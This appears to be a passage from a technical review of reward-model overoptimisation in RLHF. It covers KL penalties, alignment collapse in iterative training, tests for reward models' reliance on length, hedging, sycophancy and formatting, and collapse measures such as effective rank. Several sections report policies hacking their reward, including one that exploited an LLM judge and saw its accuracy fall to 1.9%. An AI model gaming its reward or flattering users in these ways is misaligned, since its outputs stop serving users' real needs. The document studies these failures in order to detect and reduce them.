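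Chen and colleagues' own method picks the recordings expected to be most informative for the reward model and asks a person to place each one in a single ranking. It raised the average in the lava task to 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for an improvement across the six tasks is weak. Every method did badly on one of the tasks.

### How quality changes as a policy moves

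These studies compare policies at the end of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes during optimisation. Having people judge responses throughout would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

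They measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref). The gain in gold score closely followed one of two formulas, with constants a and b that depended on the reward model:

- d(a − b·d) when they generated n responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score;
- d(a − b·log d) when they trained the policy with reinforcement learning.

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The second peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times its peak KL divergence. Larger proxy models reached higher gold scores. The gold model was itself a learned reward model, so any bias it shared with the proxies would not have shown up as a loss of quality.

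Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with newer models in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the gold model had 8 billion parameters. They compared ordinary KL-penalised training with a version that regularly replaces the reference model with the current policy. For a policy with 1 billion parameters, these resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model scored above a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1%. No fixed penalty strength matched this. The resets also improved two of the other three policies, but not the fourth, which was already at 82.5%.

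With perfect optimisation, i rounds of resets would give the same policy as a single round with the penalty divided by i. The benefit of resets must therefore come from the path that training takes, so a curve of quality against KL divergence depends on the training method as well as the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to flatter optima, where small changes to the policy have little effect on its score. During training, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own responses fell as the optimum became flatter.

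They also tried penalising the size of the policy's gradient directly, which favours flat optima. Their theory covers errors that appear as sharp peaks in the score, and they warn that the penalty could favour an optimum that is flat but wrong. A preference for length might create such an optimum, because the score can rise gently over a wide range of lengths.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the optimal policy's gain in the score it is trained on equals the penalty strength β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between that policy and the reference policy. Earlier work had given only an upper bound proportional to √KL. In their experiments on summarisation and safety, keeping the best of n responses came close to this limit, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short. Policies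 with the same KL divergence can therefore have undergone quite different amounts of optimisation.

### What a KL penalty protects and what it costs

The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the reward model overrates a response by 1, the response's weight before rescaling is 2.7 times too large at β = 1 and about 22,000 times too large at β = 0.1.

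Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this form to work out how training on a score r changes any other quantity v, such as true quality. Let w be e^(r/β) divided by its average over the reference model's responses. The average of v under the new policy is the reference model's average of v·w. Since w averages 1, the change in v is

Cov(v, w),

calculated over the reference model's responses. If r depends only on length, and correctness is independent of length in those responses, the average correctness does not change. Quality falls only if it is lower among the responses that gain weight. This condition can replace the assumption about shared resources when a policy starts from a language model.

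In the example with 10 units of effort, suppose the reference model writes answers with l = 0.5 half the time, l = 10 once in 10,000 times, and l = 2 otherwise. The score is again the length.

| Penalty strength β | Share of answers with l = 10 | Average score | Average true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01% | 1.25 | 6.97 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.58 | 6.98 | 0.09 |
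| 1 | 33% | 4.44 | 5.77 | 2.53 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 10.00 | 3.16 | 9.20 |

At β = 2, the policy mostly moves from very short answers to better ones of moderate length. At β = 0.5, it almost always writes an answer that the reference model hardly ever produced. A strong penalty prevents this but also limits improvement. Always choosing l = 2 would give a true value of 7.07, but no value of β raises the average above 6.99, because l = 10 always scores higher than l = 2.

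Ackermann and colleagues found both the benefit and the drawback in practice. They used learned reward models to train policies of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to follow instructions. A KL penalty improved the results at every size, and raised the largest policy's win rate against reference answers from 44.2% to 52.8%.

The drawback of a KL penalty is clearer in the experiments on school mathematics problems, which have checkable answers. When the reward came from an exact check of the answer and its format, a KL penalty reduced the smallest model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. When a language model judged the answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the judge. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with one. The judge was a prompted model, not a trained reward model, but the comparison shows that the value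 of a penalty depends on how easily a policy can exploit the reward. Penalising the gradient gave higher accuracy than the KL penalty in both settings.

A penalty on distance can also fail. Tien and colleagues trained a separate network to tell recorded behaviour from the policy's behaviour, and used its output to estimate the KL divergence between the two. Penalising this estimate made performance worse, because the policy could exploit errors in the network as well as in the reward model. Developers can avoid this problem with language models, since both the policy and the reference model give exact probabilities for each response.

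Averaging several reward models is another common defence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the loss from using imperfect rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of independently trained reward models in the average. The proof requires the models' errors to average out to zero. If all the models overrate long answers, averaging leaves that bias in place.

### Retraining the reward model on the policy's responses

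Developers can also collect new preferences on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, letting the user revise the proxy over time can lead to better outcomes. But the policy's responses then not only earn scores but also become the data that determine future scores.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analysed this loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then adapts to its responses. A policy that took the adaptation into account would maximise

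r(x, y) + g·I(x, y).

Here I(x, y) is how the reward model's parameters would change if response y had slightly more weight in its training data, and g describes how the policy's average score depends on those parameters. The second term, which standard training leaves out, therefore estimates how much the policy's average score would change after retraining.

In a simplified version, the term is proportional to −(r − U), where U is the true value of a response, so it lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones. Without the term, the policy moves towards responses that the reward model currently overrates. Retraining may correct that error, but by then the policy may have found another error in a region with little data. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure of the training loop alignment collapse. It can happen without the hidden state losing dimensions.

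The full objective still contains only the learned score after retraining, not the true value. Looking ahead therefore helps only if retraining brings the scores closer to the truth. If annotators also favour longer answers, new labels will confirm the reward model's error.

In a small simulation where the true value was known, the standard method first improved and then drifted away from the best behaviour, while the method with the extra term reached it. Either of two simpler changes also largely removed the problem: widening the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 units to 256, or keeping all earlier data for retraining. Keeping only the latest 500 examples did not reliably help. Keeping all the data may not work on other tasks. Tien and colleagues also kept their earlier data and added 10 new recordings in each of 50 rounds, but their policies remained poor even though their reward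 models remained accurate on test pairs.

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction. Gauthier and colleagues checked the curvature condition at 81 points in the small simulation, and it failed at all of them. Their simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

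They also tested the method on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using a reward model in which only the head could change. Another language model judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions. The corrected method won 440 comparisons against standard training, lost 256 and tied the rest. This version selected responses for training using the simulated annotator's true preferences, which a developer would not have. A version that estimated the correction from successive reward models won 242 and lost 201.

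## Which attributes does a reward score depend on, and how is that tested?

Developers can look for narrow reliance in a reward model before they train a policy on it. They can regress the scores on a list of attributes, edit responses to change one attribute at a time, train classifiers to read attributes from the hidden state, or search the hidden state for unlabeled directions. These tests can give different results for the same reward model, because a score can correlate with an attribute without depending on it, and the hidden state can contain an attribute that doesn't affect the score.

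### Regressing the score on named attributes

Regression needs a set of responses, their scores, and a measurement of every listed attribute for each response. Let Φ be the vector of a response's attribute values and r its score, all shifted to average zero. The weights that predict the score with the smallest squared error are

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φr],

where E is the average over responses. The vector E[Φr] holds each attribute's covariance with the score, and the inverse of E[ΦΦᵀ] corrects for the covariances between attributes. Each entry of g is the score's linear reliance on one attribute. It estimates how much the score changes when that attribute rises by one unit and the others on the list stay the same.

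Suppose correctness and length each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.8, and the score is simply the length. The score then also correlates at 0.8 with correctness, which could easily pass for evidence that the reward model values correctness. The formula gives a different answer:

- correctness: (0.8 − 0.8 × 1) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0
- length: (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 1

This only works if the regression includes length. A regression on correctness alone gives correctness a weight of 0.8, because correctness correlates with length, which was left out. That regression explains 64% of the variance in the score. The unexplained 36% suggests that something is missing but doesn't identify it.

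Errors in measuring attributes also distort the regression weights. If the score equals correctness, but the correctness labels contain random errors with a variance of 0.25, the regression gives correctness a weight of 0.59 and length a weight of 0.33, although length has no effect on the score. A linear regression can also miss a real dependence. If the score peaks at the average length and falls equally on both sides, the weight on length is zero.

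Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, applied this kind of regression to two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, both based on DeBERTa, a language model with 435 million parameters. The earlier model had learned from three other datasets, and the later one had also learned from the 160,800 preference pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for the presence or absence of 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. The regression was

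r = α_i + β₁t₁ + … + β₁₉t₁₉ + error,

where t_k is 1 if the text has feature k and 0 otherwise. The constant α_i absorbs whatever the two texts in pair i share, including the prompt, so the coefficients reflect differences between responses to the same prompt. Revel and colleagues call the coefficient β_k the "feature imprint" of feature k.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, whose scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on HH-RLHF therefore moved the score towards harmlessness, an intended attribute, but an eloquent response still scored 0.81 higher than an otherwise similar one.

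Labels from a language model are a likely source of measurement error. Revel and colleagues also dropped any feature that the others predicted with an R² above 0.8. This standard practice keeps the coefficients stable, but the effect of a dropped feature can then be attributed to the remaining features, as the effect of length was attributed to correctness in the example.

The later model still disagreed with the human annotators on 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Some of the reward models' apparent errors may therefore be annotator mistakes, although GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models could also share a bias.

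### Changing one attribute at a time

Natural responses differ in many ways at once, but a controlled edit changes only one attribute, so a change in the score has only one likely cause.

Length has been studied the longest. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues investigated its correlation with reward in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), and developers have since curated training data to remove the preference for long responses. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues checked whether this had worked. They tested DeBERTa, again from OpenAssistant, and four newer reward models at or near the top of a public leaderboard, three from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

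For each of a set of school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect solution from the same language model, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then asked that model to lengthen the correct solution without changing the answer, which raised the average to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives the results for the long solutions after they removed a direction for length from the hidden state.

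| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its 83.7% result came from favoring longer solutions. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often prefer a short incorrect solution to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the bias toward longer solutions overcorrected it.

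But the newer models' scores correlate positively with length, at 0.27 to 0.47, on RewardBench2, a benchmark with many kinds of prompt. The two results are compatible because longer responses in the benchmark may be better for other reasons, or the models may treat length differently outside mathematics. A developer who looked only at the correlation would probably have added a length penalty and made the fault in mathematics worse.

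Expressions of doubt also lowered scores. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When the correct answer was hedged this way and the wrong answer was not, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The study also paired hedged and direct versions of the same wrong answer, where the hedged version should score higher. Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged version for only 0.7% of the mathematics questions. AllenAI's model, however, chose it 62.6% of the time on one set of factual questions.

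To test whether scores depend on agreement with the user, they added a suggested answer to the prompt. They kept only the questions for which the reward model had scored the right option highest without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of cases in which the models preferred it ranged from 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa. It was 58% for AllenAI's model, despite that model's strong results on ordinary benchmarks.

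When the prompt listed several possible answers in a sentence, DeBERTa was more accurate if the correct one came last, while the newer models were generally more accurate if it came first.

RM-Bench tests reliance on formatting by varying the style of correct and incorrect responses. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. Their average accuracy was 88% when the correct response tended to have the better formatting, 74% when both had the same formatting, and 46% when the incorrect response had the better formatting. The last figure is below chance, so formatting often outweighed correctness.

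An edit rarely changes only one attribute. Rewriting a solution at almost three times the length may also introduce small errors or make it harder to follow, and a reward model could reasonably penalise either. Sun and colleagues came closer to isolating one attribute when they looked for features related to formatting by removing Markdown symbols while keeping every word. Edits can also test only the attributes that someone already suspects matter. A reward model that passes every edit in a fixed test set may still fail on a policy's responses, which may be unlike any in the set.

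### Removing a direction from the hidden state

The edited pairs can also locate an attribute inside the network. Fein and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the long solutions, subtracted the average for the short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then replaced each hidden state h with h − α(p·h)p, which removes the component along p entirely when α = 1. With a linear head,

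w·(h − α(p·h)p) = (w − α(w·p)p)·h,

so the removal is equivalent to a change in the head's weights. It affects the score only if w·p is not zero, which makes it a test of use as well as a repair.

For length, the repair narrowed the gap in all five models, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. For hedging, it cut the average penalty from 22.6 points to nearly zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell slightly after the length repair, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

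Several other results got worse. In one experiment, each answer ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. A well-calibrated reward model would prefer high confidence only for correct answers. The table shows the correlation between the preferred confidence level and correctness at different removal strengths.

| Reward model | Original | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
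| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Fully removing the confidence direction doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than 60% in both Llama-based models. In those two models, the direction probably carried information about correctness as well as the bias.

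Agreement was harder still. On the mathematics questions, removing the agreement direction from AllenAI's model made it accept wrong suggestions more often (88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%). On the questions the model had originally got wrong, it accepted correct suggestions far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%). In other cases, the removal made a model less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but usually made it less likely to follow correct ones too.

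The length repair also had uneven effects. It raised the reward models' average accuracy in choosing the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of this gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models barely changed. On general prompts, a version of the repair fitted to such prompts improved the choices of four models but worsened those of AllenAI's model. These results show that a direction a reward model uses can encode more than the attribute it was named after.

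### Reading attributes from the hidden state

A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict an attribute from the hidden state while the rest of the network stays fixed. Huo and colleagues built a benchmark of such probes, MRMBench, for six attributes: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each attribute they train a weight matrix W_c on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses, using the loss

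−log softmax(h W_c),

where softmax turns the classifier's outputs into probabilities and the loss uses the probability of the true label. They then measure accuracy on about 1,000 other responses. An easy version of the benchmark has two labels per attribute, such as harmful and harmless, and a hard version has three.

No reward model scored highest on every attribute. On the easy version, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B had the best average, 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline that Huo and colleagues built on the same language model.

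Five reward models have the same probe accuracy, 90.9%, on complexity in the easy version. Identical results from different networks suggest that the probes usually predicted the most common label. If so, the 90.9% accuracy is almost no evidence of what the hidden states contain.

Huo and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts the results of policy training. They trained ten reward models, using two base language models and five amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. They then trained a policy with each reward model and measured its win rate, which is how often its responses beat those of the starting policy. For every attribute, the correlation between probe accuracy and win rate was above 0.8.

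This is good evidence that probes can rank reward models trained with the same recipe. But more data and a larger base model could separately improve the probe results and the policies, so the correlation could be high even if the head used little of the information the probes detected. A stricter test would compare reward models with similar hidden states but different heads, such as the earlier Model A with its old and new heads, for which probe results would be identical.

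The length experiment by Fein and colleagues shows that how clearly a reward model represents length can differ from how much it relies on length. They trained classifiers to distinguish the hidden states of long correct solutions from those of short ones, and measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random long solution above a random short one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at least 0.996 in the four newer models and 0.837 in DeBERTa. Although DeBERTa's hidden states represented length least clearly, its accuracy changed most with length, by 34 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

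A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, because if no linear classifier can predict correctness from the hidden state, a linear head on that state cannot rank responses by correctness either.

Some reward models have named outputs. ArmoRM, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gives each response 19 scores with labels such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. A small second network uses the prompt to set how much each score counts towards the total.

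An informal audit that was not peer reviewed tested each of the 19 heads. To pass, a head had to pick the preferred response in at least 65% of pairs and meet two statistical checks. Only one head passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, but 17 passed on RewardBench, where many pairs test a specific skill. The verbosity head agreed with the annotators on 39% of the HH-RLHF pairs. In a third dataset, it picked the more verbose response in 95% of the pairs whose responses differed mainly in verbosity.

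The verbosity head therefore seems to measure verbosity, and its low agreement on HH-RLHF may only mean that annotators there didn't want verbose answers. Other heads' labels are less reliable. On pairs chosen to differ mainly in helpfulness, the safety head scored the more helpful response higher 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the helpfulness head. Even accurate labels don't show which attributes drive the total score, since the weights change from prompt to prompt.

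### Searching for directions without names

Regression, edits and probes all begin with a list of attributes. Another approach is to break the hidden state into parts and then work out what they mean.

A sparse autoencoder does this with a network that converts a hidden state h into a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from the list. Its training loss is

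‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where ĥ is the reconstruction and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations. The second term keeps most features inactive, and in practice many of the remaining ones respond to something people can recognise.

Sun and colleagues used existing autoencoders, trained on the base language model, to find features related to formatting. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes 500 responses in Markdown and a plain-text copy of each with the same words.
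2. Each feature gets a score equal to its average increase under Markdown divided by how much that increase varies between pairs, after rescaling both. The ten highest-scoring features go forward.
3. As the reward model scores new responses, the method sets those ten features to zero and passes the reconstructed hidden states on to the next layers.

Most of the candidate features were in layers 1 to 3, close to the input. One of them responded to the asterisks that mark bold text. Setting the ten features to zero raised average accuracy by 7.3 points when the formatting favoured the wrong response. It lowered accuracy by 5.1 points when the formatting favoured the correct response and by 1.0 point when the formatting was equal.

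These changes show that the scores depended on the ten features, but most of the problem remained. The gap in accuracy between favourable and unfavourable formatting fell from 42 points to 30. Reconstruction also complicates the result, because passing hidden states through the autoencoder changed the scores by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 even with no features set to zero.

Sun and colleagues argue that a sparse decomposition is necessary, because a simpler method reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. That method subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text from every hidden state, including those of plain responses. This is a crude intervention. Subtracting a fixed vector in the last layer would lower every score by the same amount and change no ranking, so any effect comes from pushing the earlier layers into unfamiliar states. Fein and colleagues removed only the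 component along a direction in the last layer and largely preserved accuracy. They studied other attributes, but their results make the claim that a sparse decomposition is necessary look too strong.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder on differences in hidden state between chosen and rejected responses, and assigns one feature in advance to each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. Extra loss terms make each assigned feature follow measured differences in its attribute and respond correctly to controlled rewrites. On new data, the average correlation between features and attributes was 0.55, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary autoencoder whose best-matching feature for each attribute was chosen after training. An autoencoder trained without supervision may therefore learn features that don't match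 the attributes people would name.

Liu and colleagues combine two rankings to find which attributes a score depends on in a new dataset. One ranks attributes by the covariance between each feature and the score, and the other by how much the scores change when they edit the head to reduce its dependence on each attribute. Neither ranking needs preference labels. In 97% of trials, 200 examples led to the same choice of attribute as the full dataset. The chosen attributes varied between datasets and between reward models, so a bias found in one setting may not be the main one in another.

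Applying the chosen edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, and from 32.8% to 50.8%, or about chance, on a set of human preferences that conflict with superficial style. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 331 words on average after training on one original reward model and 285 after training on the edited version. A language model judged the second policy's answers to be slightly better.

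The size of the gain depended heavily on the direction of the edit. Editing the head along the vector that the autoencoder uses to reconstruct a feature gained about half a point on each benchmark. Liu and colleagues used the covariance between the hidden state and the feature, and gained between 6 and 16 points with a single edit. The covariance direction includes everything that tends to change with the attribute, which makes the edit more powerful but riskier.

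In the earlier example, suppose the hidden state is (correctness, length), with a correlation of 0.8, and the head is (1, 1). The covariance direction for length is (0.8, 1). Removing it completely leaves a score proportional to correctness − 0.8 × length. This score is uncorrelated with length overall, but it falls as length increases if correctness is held fixed, and its correlation with correctness drops from 0.95 to 0.60. Clean controlled edits would give the direction (0, 1), and removing that would leave a score that depends only on correctness. To limit the damage, Liu and colleagues choose the strength of each edit so that accuracy on validation data falls by no more than a fixed amount.

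Principal component analysis needs neither an autoencoder nor a list. Let d be the difference in hidden state between the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. The analysis finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, ordered by the average squared size λ_k of the differences along them. Decomposed reward models use each of these directions as a separate head. For an existing reward model, the average squared margin splits into one term per direction:

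E[(w·d)²] = λ₁(w·v₁)² + λ₂(w·v₂)² + …

If a few terms dominate, the score depends on few directions, even if the developer cannot say what they represent. These directions may not match single attributes. For example, if correctness and length are correlated at 0.8 and the score equals length, differences between random responses give the components "correctness plus length" and "correctness minus length". The first accounts for 90% of the average squared margin, which could wrongly suggest that the score also rewards correctness. Components that matter little to the score can also come first, because their order depends on the hidden state, not the head.

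Finding an unexpected attribute would take further steps. A developer could read the responses that score highest along an important direction, guess what they have in common, and test the guess with controlled edits. Sun et al. and Liu et al. started from named attributes, so their results don't show how often this would work.

Fein and colleagues came closer with a measure of writing style that doesn't require a description of the style. They calculated how probable each response was under one language model, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for nine others. A high value means that the response is unusually typical of the first model. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The average absolute correlation across all ten language models was only about 0.1. These correlations come from natural responses,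 so, as in any regression with a missing attribute, text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may score higher because it is better.

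## How is collapse measured in hidden states and scores?

Measures of collapse count the directions in which a set of hidden states varies, or describe how widely a set of scores spreads. They require no preference labels. Unlike tests of reliance, they also need neither a list of attributes nor someone to interpret the directions found. However, several technical choices can change the result greatly while the reward model's behaviour stays the same.

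### From responses to singular values

The usual procedure for hidden states has four steps:

1. Choose n responses and run each one through the reward model with its prompt.
2. Record each response's hidden state as one row of a matrix.
3. Centre the matrix by subtracting the average hidden state from every row.
4. Compute the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the centred matrix.

The singular value σ_k measures how far the hidden states spread along the kth of a set of perpendicular directions, ordered from most spread to least. The variance along direction k is λ_k = σ_k²/(n − 1), and its share of the total variance is p_k = λ_k/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

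The relevant hidden state is the one the reward head receives, normally at the last token. Averaging over all tokens would include vectors that the head never uses.

The result also depends on how many responses the developer collects for each prompt. Suppose a hidden state stores the prompt's topic in 50 directions but distinguishes responses to the same prompt in only one. With one response per prompt, the procedure would count about 50 directions. But a reward model only compares responses to the same prompt, and those differ along a single direction. The developer can detect this by collecting several responses to each prompt and subtracting each prompt's own average in step 3.

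### Counting the directions in use

The simplest measures turn the shares p_k into a single count. Effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …).

If 97% of the variance lies along one direction and 1% along each of three others, the entropy is 0.168 and the effective rank is 1.18. If the variance is split equally among the four directions, the entropy is log 4 and the effective rank is 4.

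The participation ratio is 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …), which gives 1/0.9412 = 1.06 in the first case and 4 in the second. The stable rank is 1/p₁, so it depends only on the largest share.

| Measure | Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | Four equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, from variances | 1.18 | 4 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 2.23 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 1.06 | 4 |
| Stable rank | 1.03 | 4 |

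The table has two rows for effective rank because researchers use two versions. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) computes the shares from the variances, as above. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) and *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) instead divide each singular value by the sum of the singular values. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so their shares are more even: 0.77 for the largest and 0.08 for each of the others. With these shares, the same hidden states have an effective rank of 2.23. Effective ranks from studies that use different versions are therefore not comparable.

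Hidden states are isotropic if they vary equally in every direction. Researchers often check this by averaging the cosine similarity of pairs of hidden states, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. This average can be misleading after the hidden states are centred by subtracting their mean. If the centred hidden states lie on a line, with half on each side of the mean, about half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and half have −1, so the average is close to 0, just as it is for isotropic hidden states. The average squared cosine distinguishes the two cases because it is 1 for hidden states on a line and 1/d for isotropic hidden states with d dimensions.

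Andriopoulos and colleagues use NRC1, a statistic designed for neural regression collapse, in which the hidden states of a network with m outputs shrink towards m directions. They find the m directions of greatest variance in the original hidden states. They then centre the hidden states, scale each one to length 1, and average the squared length of the part of each scaled vector that lies outside those directions. A reward model with a single score has m = 1, so NRC1 is 0 if its hidden states all lie on a line and 0.75 if they are isotropic in four dimensions.

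All these measures assume that hidden states vary along straight directions, so unlike intrinsic dimension, they overcount dimensions when the states lie on a curved surface. Andriopoulos and colleagues found such curvature in a network that controls a simulated running robot. Its hidden states had an intrinsic dimension of 3.6. Projecting all of them onto the same four directions left an error of 0.084, but fitting four directions separately around each point, using its 64 nearest neighbours, left an error of only 0.00035.

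A reward model can have a low effective rank and still distinguish between responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits a reward model's excess loss (its loss above the best possible value) into two parts. The first is an embedding loss, which arises when the network gives the same hidden state to responses that people would distinguish. The second arises because one score per response can't reproduce every pattern of preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If each response's hidden state is at its own point on a line, the effective rank is 1 but the embedding loss is zero.

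### What changes the numbers but not the behaviour

Centring has a large effect on the effective rank. Model A from the earlier example stores correctness, relevance, clarity and length in four entries of equal variance, and its score is twice the length. Suppose a developer adds 10 to the length entry of every response. Every score rises by 20, so comparisons between responses stay the same. If the developer then skips centring (step 3), the shares become 0.971 for length and 0.010 for each of the others, and the effective rank drops from 4 to 1.18. The RankMe formula does not include centring, whereas *Predict and Reconstruct* applies its formulas to centred vectors.

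Scaling can have the same effect even after centring. If the developer multiplies Model A's length entry by 10 and divides its weight in the head by 10, every score stays the same, but the variances become 1, 1, 1 and 100, and the effective rank is again 1.18. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation before step 4 removes this effect, but an entry containing only slight noise then counts as much as any other.

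A few directions with very large variance, which are common in language models, also affect the measures differently. Suppose the hidden states vary equally in 100 directions, and we add another direction with 100 times the variance of each. If the head gives the new direction no weight, the scores don't change.

| Measure | 100 equal directions | With the large direction |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, from singular values | 100 | 89 |
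| Effective rank, from variances | 100 | 20 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 4.0 |
| Stable rank | 100 | 2 |

*Predict and Reconstruct* describes stable rank as less sensitive than effective rank to outlying singular values. That is true for very small singular values, but in the example stable rank is more sensitive to a very large one. Reporting at least two measures helps because a wide gap between them suggests that a few directions dominate.

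The number of responses sets a limit as well. After centring, n responses can vary in at most n − 1 directions, and the count is biased downwards long before it reaches that limit. For normally distributed hidden states, the measured participation ratio is roughly

1 / (1/P + 1/n),

where P is the true value. If P is 4,096, a sample of 200 responses gives about 191, and even 25,600 responses give only about 3,530. If P is 50, on the other hand, 200 responses already give 40.

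*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports this problem for three language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In 200 samples, 96 to 107 directions were needed to cover 95% of the variance in the models' gradients. But the leading 128 directions were not stable between halves of the sample, so these counts describe the samples rather than the models. The study did not measure hidden states, but the same statistical limit applies to them.

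### What RankMe predicts

Much of the interest in effective rank comes from self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels. A common method trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same image. The network could do this by giving every image the same vector, so researchers need a way to detect collapse. Garrido and colleagues proposed effective rank, under the name RankMe, as a label-free way to predict how useful a network's vectors would be.

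In one study, researchers trained 110 image networks with five self-supervised methods, varying the loss weights, learning rate and other settings. They computed each network's effective rank from its vectors for 25,600 images, taken from the end of a group of extra layers used only during training. They then removed those layers and trained linear classifiers on the vectors from the layer beneath. Within each method, networks with a higher effective rank usually had more accurate classifiers, both on the images used for training and on other datasets. The pattern also held for small nonlinear classifiers. Choosing the settings with the highest rank gave almost the same accuracy as choosing them with labels.

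Garrido and colleagues note that a high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. On a dataset of car photographs, for example, the best network trained with one of the methods did not have the highest rank. They also advise against comparing ranks between training methods, because other factors affect performance too.

*LiDAR* (2023) later reported that RankMe correlated poorly with performance for most of the models it tested. In one method, I-JEPA, the rank rose early in training and then fell quickly, and performance peaked far from the point of highest rank. The paper proposes a measure that treats each original image as its own class and counts only the directions that help distinguish one image from another, so variation that is useless for the training task doesn't raise the count. This measure correlated highly with performance for all the models.

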